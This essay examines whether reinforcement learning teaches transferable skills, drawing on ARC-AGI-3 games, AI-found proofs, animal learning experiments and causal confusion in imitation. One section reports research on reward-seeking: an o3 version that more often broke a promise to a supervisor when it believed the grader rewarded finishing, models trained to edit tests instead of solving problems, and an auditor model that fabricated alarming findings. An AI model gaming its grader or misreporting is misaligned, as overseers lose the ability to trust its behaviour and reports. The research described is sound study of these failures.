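Abdulsalam and colleagues could trace a new skill to reinforcement learning because they wrote the pretraining data themselves and tested the model before and after RL. Outsiders can rarely do either with *frontier models*, the most capable commercial systems, because developers keep most of the training data and methods secret and usually release only the finished model.

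If a frontier model solves an unfamiliar problem, we learn that the whole system can solve it, meaning the network, its harness and the computation it used. We don't learn which stage of training produced the ability, or whether the developers had trained the model on similar problems. The result can still refute a claim that no such system could handle a particular kind of novelty.

### Games without instructions

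ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small visual games with no stated rules or goal. A player might discover that one key moves a square, that touching a cross changes the square's shape, and that a door opens only for the right shape. Each level builds on the previous ones, so a player has to apply what it has learned and revise it when something new appears. Earlier ARC tests were static puzzles with worked examples, as *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) explains.

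ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, wrote in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that it wanted games that are easy for people and hard for AI, and a score that compares how efficiently the two learn. *VISTA* (2026), which tests a way of presenting the games to language models, describes the scoring. A system gets full credit for a level if it takes as many actions as first-time human players did, up to 115 percent if it takes fewer, partial credit if it takes more, and none if it doesn't finish. Later levels count for more, and the score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

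Suppose a game has five levels with weights 1 to 5, and a system finishes only the first three, each with the maximum bonus. Its credit is (1 + 2 + 3) × 1.15 / 15 = 46 percent, but the cap reduces this to 6/15, or 40 percent. To score 100 percent, a system must finish every level and be about as economical as the human players.

Counting actions penalizes blind search. An earlier preview of the benchmark ranked systems by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports a limit of eight hours, shared among three games, at ten steps a second, which allows up to 96,000 steps per game. With that many steps, a program can try many actions without understanding what they do.

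A low score may also reflect a model's difficulty in perceiving the task. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games that imitate the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games. People were more efficient than models on the originals, but not on the text versions. The translation was inexact because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial, but the result suggests that part of the early gap between people and models came from perceiving the grid rather than from working out the rules.

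The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the benchmark launched in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1 percent. By September, *Witness* (2026) cited a report of about 99 percent on the public games with the right harness. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on that setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

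OpenAI used the same model in both runs, so the setup probably accounts for most of the 29.7-point difference. The standard result understates what the model could do, but a reader who saw only the perfect score might credit the network with something that the setup supplied.

### The argument from new video games

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and colleagues argue that AI systems still can't play a video game they have never seen. They write that when a language model plays a new game, "the result is almost certain failure" (quoted in Popular Science, *Humans can still beat AI at video games*).

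NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* argues that agents trained by RL overfit to the game they practise, as the HackAtari experiments also found. It adds that language models learn mostly from text, which contains few sequences of game states and actions, and that their successes at well-known games rely on software written for those games.

The argument was circulating by late March 2026, when AInauten published *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* (2026), a summary of an interview with Togelius. The summary mentions one exception, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that Togelius co-wrote, tested GPT-4o-mini on 118 games and nine models on six games. The evidence therefore comes from models at least two generations old. "Almost certain failure" fitted the ARC-AGI-3 scores at launch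 but no longer describes how frontier models do on those games.

Togelius and colleagues, however, propose a harder test than ARC-AGI-3. They want a system that can learn any new game in about the time a skilled person takes, perhaps tens of hours, without earlier exposure or massive simulation. ARC-AGI-3 games are small and turn-based, whereas many commercial games run in real time and may require a player to use something from the first hour in the thirtieth. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 therefore don't establish whether a system could meet this standard.

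We also don't know how new the ARC-AGI-3 games were to the models that now do well on them. Anyone can study the 25 public games and write thousands more in the same style, and developers have good reasons to train on games anyway. Google DeepMind (2026), for example, is building a portfolio of games with commercial studios to challenge its SIMA agents, hoping that the agents' skills will one day transfer to real-world problems.

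Suppose a developer trained a model by RL on 10,000 imitation ARC games, and it then succeeded on unseen ARC games. This would resemble the success of AdA, DeepMind's agent that learned to discover each task's hidden rules. Compared with success by a model that had never practised anything similar, it would be weaker evidence that the model could handle a wholly unfamiliar game, but better evidence that RL can teach something transferable, since we would know where the skill came from and that it worked under new rules. Without similar practice, success would show transfer to tasks much further from the training data, but we couldn't say whether RL or pretraining had made it possible.

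Across the games in ARC-AGI-3, what a player learns on one level usually helps on the next. A further test could break this pattern with a game whose second level reverses the first level's rule. A model that relied only on this pattern would do badly, while one that kept testing whether the rule still held would recover after a few moves.

### New proofs and ordinary research

Mathematics provides more striking examples of novelty. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-open question about which optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). A month later, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing.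 Its system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

A model can't recall a construction that didn't exist yet. A shortcut also can't explain a valid proof, because a misleading cue may lead a model to try a step but can't make that step valid.

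Epoch AI, a research group, found much less originality when it gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Their similar benchmark scores were therefore a poor guide to how well each model's abilities carried over to Epoch's work.

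The two kinds of evidence are compatible. If a system tries 500 open problems and has a 2 percent chance of solving each, it will produce about ten proofs, but its average performance will still be poor. The public hears about the successes, while Epoch graded every answer. A mathematician can also tell a finished proof from a failed attempt, so a system can try many ideas and keep the one that works. Someone writing a research report has no similar way to check whether a finding is the important one.

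Neither result isolates the contribution of RL. A new proof may depend on mathematics from pretraining, on habits of reasoning that RL strengthened, and on a harness that runs many attempts. A dull research report may reflect a lack of suitable RL, or RL that rewarded the first acceptable answer. To separate these causes, someone would have to test the same model before RL on the same tasks, with the same harness and amount of computation.

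### Learning what the grader wants

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) makes a comparison of this kind between versions of one model, though it examines motives rather than skill. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in an RL run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was coming to pursue the approval of its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

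When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about the preferences of graders and users. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted, so the model had no examples of AI behaviour to imitate.

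If p is how often a copy uses a given style, the measure is

gap = logit(p if the grader prefers the style) − logit(p if users prefer it)

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but models sometimes recognised such prompts as tests and chose whatever they thought the test rewarded.

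Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, although a model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They then applied the method to o3, comparing the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during RL. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become better at learning from documents.

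In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without the tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the model broke its promise, and the gap calculated from those percentages.

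| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40 | 24 | 0.7 |
| Late in RL | 87 | 9 | 4.2 |

The late version kept its promise 91 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that favored honesty, even though they also described leaders who wanted the task finished. An honesty test under those conditions would have been a very misleading guide to its behavior under a different grader.

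A second comparison before and after RL uses two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. On short Python tasks, gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 33 percentage points before this training and 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the training had apparently taught these models something broader than how to do that.

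### A shortcut that variety does not remove

These results raise the possibility that RL teaches transferable knowledge of how graders work. In the lever rooms, varying the lamp independently of the reward makes following the lamp a losing policy, but no variation can make satisfying the grader a losing policy, because the grader's judgement determines the reward. The grader corresponds to the cable in that example. A reward-seeking model has learned the true causal structure of its training, though its designers hoped it would learn to do the tasks for their own sake.

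More varied training may even encourage models to reason about what will be rewarded. *Physics of RL* explores this with a simple mathematical model. Such reasoning can help on every kind of task, while a habit that suits one kind earns reward only there. In the model, the reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough.

The knowledge can transfer only if it is about graders in general. Schoen, who co-authored the o3 study, comments that models reason about the likely graders in a wide range of situations, and in some coding environments search for a literal grading program. Højmark and colleagues also describe an Anthropic finding that Claude Fable 5 internally represented environments that were easy to cheat differently from those that were hard to cheat, and that this distinction grew during training. Suppressing the model's representation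 of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward, so the model was using that information to earn reward.

It is unclear how general the effect is. The o3 evidence comes from a single RL run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the increase was smaller and less consistent on two of the four main sets of tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model would be ambiguous in this way, because they had to refine their documents and training extensively before the method worked.

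To explain why one run produces a trait and another doesn't, researchers need to measure what training favours. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper tests the framework on several RL pipelines and models. Arguments about these pressures have so far been mostly qualitative, and the measurements are meant to give researchers common ground for comparing and testing them.

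This problem is similar to the lamp and cable example, but with traits instead of cues. Suppose answers that mention a grader earn more reward. Thinking about the grader may have improved them, or longer answers may both score better and mention graders more often. RL makes the trait more common either way, but a developer who wants to reverse the change needs to know which explanation is right, because penalising length would help only in the second case.

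### Long and messy work

Knowing how graders work is most useful on tasks that have a grader. In June 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubted that what models learn through RL would transfer to long, messy work, where feedback comes slowly. Togelius and colleagues make a related point when they compare programming to a game with clear rules and immediate feedback, which models have mastered through extensive training on that particular game.

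Slow feedback is a serious obstacle for RL. A modest run with 5,000 prompts and eight answers per prompt needs 40,000 scores. One machine can finish the scoring in about 11 hours if a program checks each answer in a second, but it needs about 110 years if each answer requires a day-long experiment.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learns to suggest improvements to other language models. Testing each suggestion properly would require training a model, so a second language model uses records of real experiments to predict the gain, and that prediction serves as the reward. This makes feedback fast, but it also rewards the first model for suggesting whatever the predictor overrates.

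The best reply to Patel so far comes from a task without a simple answer key. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to uncover hidden behaviours in other models through conversations of many turns. The trained model scored 72.7 on their measure of audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Its realism score also rose from 4.6 to 14.0, although no part of the reward was specifically for realism. The improvement carried over to a different harness and to harder targets, whose hidden behaviours came from fine-tuning instead of written instructions. Because Rosu and Wang tracked the same model through RL, its gains are much easier to attribute to RL than a frontier model's score on ARC-AGI-3 is.

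Rosu and Wang's first two reward schemes failed. One rewarded the auditor model for how concerning its findings were, and the other for identifying the planted behaviour. The model learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. Its investigations improved only when a judge compared them in pairs and some of the targets had no planted behaviour. When Rosu and Wang had planted the behaviour, they could check the auditor's conclusions against it. On a project that takes months, the people in charge may not know the right answer until long after the reward has been given.

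## Animals, people and learners trained without reward

Psychologists faced the same uncertainty long before anyone trained a language model. A rat that runs through a maze correctly may know the layout, or may have learned only to turn left at one corner and right at the next. Geirhos and colleagues recount a case in which rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint, although they seemed to be using its colours. This was surprising because rats have poor colour vision, and the ability disappeared when the experimenters controlled for smell.

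### Mazes without food

Stimulus-response theory held that experience strengthens connections between what an animal senses and what it does. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes this theory as the foundation of psychology in the first half of the twentieth century. The psychologist Edward Tolman thought it was too limited and proposed that rats build a "cognitive map" of their surroundings.

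His best-known evidence came from experiments on *latent learning*. Rats explored a maze of 14 T-shaped junctions with no food in it, and showed little sign of improving. When food appeared at the end some days later, they quickly did better than rats that had found food there from their first run. They could hardly have learned every turn from a few rewards, so they must have learned something about the maze beforehand.

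What the rats learned, and whether they needed reward to learn it, is less certain. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and objected that many present these experiments as proof that learning needs no reinforcement and that only a cognitive map can explain the results. A maze without food may still offer rewards. Theorists have long suggested that curiosity drives such exploration, according to *Curiosity shapes spatial exploration and cognitive map formation in humans*, and leaving the maze may also be a reward.

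Jonson (1957), in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, tested a rival explanation in which the rat needs no map. A rat may tire of dead ends and start to avoid them. It also gets more practice on the true path than on any dead end, because it must take that path to reach the exit.

How a rat explores a maze without reward also affects how fast it learns once food is added. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, review an experiment by Karn and Munn in which rats learned fastest if their unrewarded runs had ended where food would later appear. Rats that had explored for as long but were removed from arbitrary places learned more slowly, though still faster than rats with no experience of the maze.

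Menezes and colleagues explain this with the *successor representation*, a record of which places tend to follow each action. If M(s, a, s′) is the expected number of later visits to place s′ after action a in place s, with later visits counting for less, then

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) × R(s′)

where the sum runs over all places and R(s′) is the reward at s′. An agent can learn M without any reward, then work out the value of every action as soon as it finds food.

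But M depends on how the agent behaved while exploring. Suppose that turning left at a fork leads straight to a box, and turning right leads to a second fork with a box on one side and a dead end on the other. After the agent has explored, an experimenter puts 3 pellets in the first box and 5 in the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, turning left is worth 3 and turning right is worth up to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If the agent took the dead end half the time while exploring, its successor representation gives the right turn a value of only 0.9 × 0.5 × 5 = 2.25, so the agent goes left. If it took the dead end a tenth of the time, the value is 4.05 and the agent goes right.

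In simulations, agents that had explored towards the future goal learned faster than those that had explored at random or towards the wrong place. This matches the rats' behaviour fairly well, but it doesn't rule out that the rats had learned a better map. In another experiment, rats that had repeatedly found a platform in one part of a pool were at first slower than inexperienced rats to find it in a new position, but soon became faster. Even a rat with a perfect map of the pool would look first where the platform used to be.

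### When the reward loses its value

*Devaluation* tests whether an animal that has learned to act for a reward knows which reward its action brings. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food that didn't depend on the lever. They then made one of the two foods unpleasant by pairing it with an injection that caused nausea. Afterward, they returned the rats to the lever but gave them no food for pressing it.

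In a test without food, rats that had come to dislike the food they used to get by pressing a lever pressed less than rats that had come to dislike a different food. They could not have learned to stop during the test, because pressing never produced the unpleasant food. A general effect of nausea cannot explain the difference either, because both groups had been made nauseous. The rats must have combined two facts that they had learned separately: what the lever produced, and what that food was now worth.

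The usual account is that long training turns such actions into *habits*, which continue even after the reward loses its value. *Investigating habits* describes early experiments in which rats pressed less for a devalued reward if their training had stopped soon after they mastered the task. In later work by Adams, rats with much more training went on pressing. Some reinforcement learning agents similarly stop using a fact once they have settled on a route.

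Later experiments make the shift look much less dependable. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a review, notes that in many studies actions did not become habitual even after extensive training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had pressed a lever for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less after free access to alcohol. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (Iguchi, 2017) found that devaluation affected rats' pressing in the middle of training, but not early or late. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to produce habits in people.

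Whether an animal forms a habit may depend more on how it earns its reward than on how much it practises. Habits seem to form more readily when pressing a lever faster brings hardly any more food. Suppose a pellet becomes available after a random wait averaging 60 seconds, and the next press collects it. A rat that presses every 6 seconds gets a pellet about every 63 seconds. Pressing twice as often shortens that to about 61.5 seconds, which gives the rat only 2.4 percent more food. If instead one press in twenty produced a pellet on average, pressing twice as often would double the rat's food. Under the timed schedule, the rat therefore gets little evidence from its own behaviour that pressing matters.

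A rat that keeps pressing a lever may still know what the lever produces. The test shows what controls the rat's behaviour at that moment, and a rat acting out of habit can have knowledge that it would use in other circumstances.

### New problems of a familiar kind

Harry Harlow's experiments on monkeys, published in 1949, are an early version of testing on unseen levels. A monkey chose between two objects, one of which covered food. The food stayed under the same object for several trials, and then Harlow started again with two new objects. The monkey had to guess on the first trial with each pair, but the result showed which object covered the food. With early pairs, monkeys did little better than chance on the second trial, but after hundreds of pairs they chose correctly on it more than 90 percent of the time.

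Harlow said that the monkeys had formed a *learning set*, or learned how to learn. They couldn't have memorised which objects had food under them, because the objects were new. But a simple rule would explain the result: choose the same object again if it had food under it, and otherwise switch. Harlow later described the improvement as the gradual loss of unhelpful tendencies, such as a preference for one side.

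This rule, like switching levers after a failure, works throughout one family of problems but can fail outside it. If the food moved to the other object after every trial, a monkey that followed the rule would choose the wrong object on every trial after the first, while a monkey choosing at random would be right half the time.

### A trap in a tube

The trap-tube test comes closer to testing whether an animal understands how the world works. The animal uses a stick to push food out of a clear horizontal tube. A well in the middle of the tube's floor catches the food if the animal pushes it the wrong way. An animal may succeed because it knows that things fall into holes, or because it has learned to put the stick in at the end farther from the food.

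To tell these apart, experimenters turn the tube over so that the well is on top and can't catch anything. In a 1994 study by Visalberghi and Limongelli, only one of four capuchin monkeys had learned to avoid the trap, and she kept avoiding it when it was harmless. Her behavior looks like a rule about position, but even someone who understands the tube has no reason to stop avoiding the trap, because avoiding it has no disadvantage. Silva and colleagues later found that adult people also tend to avoid the harmless trap.

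Apes did better when they could choose how to move the food. Mulcahy and Call (2006) let ten great apes push it away or rake it towards themselves. Two orangutans and a chimpanzee avoided the trap only when it could catch the food, which a fixed rule about position can't explain. The same three failed when they had to push, so an experimenter who had tested only pushing would have concluded that they knew nothing about traps.

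Taylor and colleagues (2009) tested New Caledonian crows, three of which learned to avoid a trap in a tube. They still avoided it when the researchers removed incidental features that had accompanied success, and they then solved a similar problem that looked quite different, on a table. They failed when the tube contained both a trap and another hole. Taylor and colleagues favoured causal reasoning as the explanation. A rule such as "move food away from holes" would also fit the successes, and it would fit the failure because it doesn't determine which way to move the food when there are holes on both sides. This rule is still more general than one about which end of the tube to use, and it reflects something true about why food disappears.

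### People and causal schemas

People can sometimes carry a pattern of cause and effect from one problem to another. *Human Causal Transfer* describes OpenLock, a virtual escape room in which participants had to move levers in the right order to open a door. Some rooms had a *common-cause* structure, in which one cause has several effects, and others had a *common-effect* structure, in which several causes have the same effect.

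One group went straight to rooms with four active levers. The others first solved six rooms with three active levers, then tried a room with four that had either the same structure or the other one. Both of these conditions gave general practice with levers, so comparing them isolates the effect of knowing the structure. Earlier experience of the same structure helped when that structure was common-cause, the easier of the two.

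DDQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning agent, did not use a structure across rooms the way people did. As with the altered Atari games, people had a lifetime of relevant practice and the agent had none, so the result is evidence against DDQN as a model of human learning, but not against reward training in general.

People also learn false links when several processes happen together. In a recent experiment, 100 people chose two parts for a "builder" robot, which then produced a new robot with two parts. Each builder part caused one part of the new robot. If an antenna produces an arm and a head produces a body, someone who sees the antenna and head used together sees four possible links, only two of which are causal. To find out what the antenna does, they need to see it used with a different part.

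For half the participants, each builder part produced a part of the same category, so heads produced heads. Their choices depended more on the true links and less on the false ones than the choices of participants for whom the categories did not match. People whose choices depended more on false links did relatively better on robots that appeared often in training, as we would expect if they had learned common combinations rather than separate causes.

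However, the matching categories did not detectably improve people's performance on new combinations. The researchers suggest the task was too simple and short to show a difference, and their simulations with 1,080 training trials instead of 72 did produce one. In other simulations, false links did more damage when causes formed longer chains, because each false link led to others.

A brain-imaging experiment with 26 volunteers tested whether learning from reward and learning from experience alone leave separate traces in the brain. The volunteers moved around a grid of pictures by following highlighted squares. One sequence of four pictures always led to a reward, while another came up just as often without one. The volunteers learned the rewarded sequence backwards, starting with the pictures nearest the reward. They also got faster at moving through the unrewarded sequence, so they had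 learned its order too.

Days later, the volunteers saw the pictures again in a scanner while doing a task in which neither sequence mattered. Activity in the temporal pole and the posterior orbitofrontal cortex still followed the order of the rewarded sequence, with no sign of fading during the session. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and a region on the border of the hippocampus and amygdala reflected both the rewarded sequence and the statistics of the current task. Reward may leave a fairly rigid record of a successful sequence alongside more flexible knowledge. The scans are correlational, so they can't show whether either kind of activity guides what people do. In a neural network, researchers would test this by changing the activations.

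### Shortcuts in image classifiers

Image classifiers learn from correctly labelled pictures, without rewards or actions, and they also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach, and that label an empty green hillside as a flock of grazing sheep. Standard networks classify a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant because they rely more on texture than on shape.

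A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan, which helped in training because some hospitals had far more pneumonia than others.

Suppose half the scans come from a hospital where 80 percent of patients have pneumonia and half from one where 10 percent do. A network that answers "pneumonia" for every scan from the first hospital and "healthy" for every scan from the second is right 85 percent of the time, even though it can't tell sick patients from healthy ones at either hospital. It will do just as well on new scans from the same two hospitals, so collecting a million more there would not expose the mistake. Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large and varied datasets usually contain many opportunities for this kind of shortcut.

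### More information and worse driving

Imitation adds a complication, because the learner has to act on what it has learned. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive by copying a person. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that can see the light may learn to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded braking very well. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A network that can't see the dashboard has to use the sight of the pedestrian instead. De Haan and colleagues call the first network's mistake *causal misidentification*, now usually known as *causal confusion*.

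An imitator that can see its own previous action can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a driver brakes for 30 consecutive video frames in every 300. The rule "do what you did in the last frame" is wrong only when the driver starts or stops braking, so it is right in 298 of the 300 frames, or 99.3 percent. But a car that follows this rule and isn't braking at the start will never brake.

De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the expert's previous action to the imitator's input in several standard tasks, including Pong. Imitators given this action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves on held-out recordings more accurately but scored fewer points when they played.

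*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the experimenters had added the misleading cue in these tasks. It argues that copying the previous action is also common in more realistic settings, where the imitator sees a history of recent observations. De Haan and colleagues cite earlier driving experiments by Wang and colleagues that fit this, in which two networks of the same design learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and only one received the car's recent path.

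| Measure | With the car's history | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions needed | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

Some researchers blame such failures on *covariate shift* instead, in which an imitator's small errors take it into situations that the expert never met, where it has no examples to follow. Covariate shift would affect both drivers, so it doesn't easily explain why the one with more information did worse, but the two problems can aggravate each other. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes these failures as an unsolved hazard of imitation. Robots that learn from demonstrations still associate actions with a camera angle and ignore their instructions, and each fix has so far worked for only one kind of case.

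To find the right inputs, de Haan and colleagues first train one network to imitate the expert using any subset of them. A list G of ones and zeros marks which inputs the network may use, so n inputs give 2ⁿ possible lists, or 1,024 if n is 10. All the useful lists may fit the recordings about equally well, so the researchers need more information to choose between them. In one version of the method, they let the network drive with different lists and favour those that give the highest total reward. In the other, they ask the expert what to do in situations where different lists lead the network to different actions.

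*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) presents another method, which needs neither reward nor further questions to the expert. The researchers choose the starting state of each demonstration and use the results to work out which inputs to hide from the imitator. On CartPole and a simulated robot arm, imitators trained this way performed nearly as well as imitators whose misleading inputs had been removed by hand.

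### Can passive data teach causes?

The failures of classifiers and imitators seem to support Pearl's argument that a system can't learn causes by fitting data it has only observed. A small example makes the argument concrete. Two switches are each on half the time, and they match 90 percent of the time. Either the first controls the second or the second controls the first. The probability of any combination factors equally well both ways:

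P(first) × P(second | first) = P(second) × P(first | second)

So no amount of watching can distinguish the two possibilities. But when someone turns the first switch on, the second will be on with probability 0.9 if the first controls it and 0.5 if it doesn't.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, accept this but dispute the conclusion drawn from it. A learner that only reads may read about experiments, and the results in a scientific paper come from interventions even if the reader didn't perform them. A passive learner might therefore learn a strategy for experimenting, then use it to discover new causes once it can act.

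They tested this with five variables, A to E. In every episode, a program generated a new diagram of which variables affected which. An expert set each variable in turn, watched what happened to the rest, and then chose the intervention that would most increase a target variable. The agent learned only by imitating recordings of this expert. D never affected E in the recordings, even indirectly.

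In the test diagrams, D had the strongest influence on E. The agent now chose its own actions and had to raise E. It tried each variable, found that changing D changed E, and used D, earning close to the best possible reward. An agent that had learned only which variables usually matter would have ignored D. The agent's choices were closer to the optimal ones than to those of several simpler rules, such as relying on correlations or repeating whichever action had been followed by the highest value of E.

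Agents that could experiment before choosing did much better than agents that could only watch the variables or that went straight to the choice. Agents also did better when the recordings were more varied. The original training set allowed 1,277 different diagrams. With 428, agents handled new diagrams less well, and with 195 they did poorly and got worse as training went on.

These agents could see their own previous action, the same information that misled de Haan's imitators. Whether an agent can safely imitate from an input depends on how the expert used it. Here the expert chose which variable to test next by looking at which one it had just tested, so the agents could rely on their previous action. The same input can mislead an agent imitating a driver, who doesn't decide to brake because of having just braked.

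Explanations in language can also teach an agent which feature matters when its training examples don't show it. In another of Lampinen and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to pick the odd one out from a group of objects. In training, the right object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the expert's choices didn't show which feature mattered. Some agents also learned to predict sentences explaining the choices in terms of one feature, such as shape. When a different object was later unique in each feature, those agents tended to choose the one that was unique in the feature they had learned to explain. A CoinRun agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level has a similar ambiguity about whether the goal is the coin or the end of the level, but it gets no explanations to resolve it.

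Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained without reward, could do a text version of the task when given four worked examples. It could experiment on a feature that had never been the correct one in the examples and then use it, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers chose the examples that worked best on the familiar features, so the result shows what the model could do with good prompting.

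The causal diagrams were small, and the agents got the strategy of testing each variable from the expert rather than inventing it. Lampinen and colleagues expect agents that also train by acting to be generally more robust than agents that learn only passively.

### Which actions help

An agent that learned to drive from reward would soon stop waiting for the brake light before braking, because its own actions would cause crashes that exposed the mistake. In the Frozen T-Maze, PPO agents also acted throughout training, but once they had settled on their two routes, none of their actions broke the correlation between location and the signal.

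Suppose someone adds a switch for the lamp in the lever rooms. One agent pulls levers in 1,000 rooms and never touches the switch, so the lamp agrees with the live lever every time. A second learner only reads records of 100 rooms in which a coin toss set the lamp, so the lamp agrees with the live lever about 50 times. The second learner has the evidence to reject the lamp as a guide to the live lever, which the first lacks despite having ten times as much experience.

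The reader's advantage would shrink if the 100 records were mixed, unmarked, with records of 900 ordinary rooms. The lamp would then be right in about 950 of the 1,000 rooms, and a learner that found the cable hard to trace might rely on the lamp instead. If each record included a note of who set the lamp, the reader would know which 100 to trust. An agent at the switch doesn't need the note, because it knows when it has set the lamp itself, but it does need a reason to try the switch.
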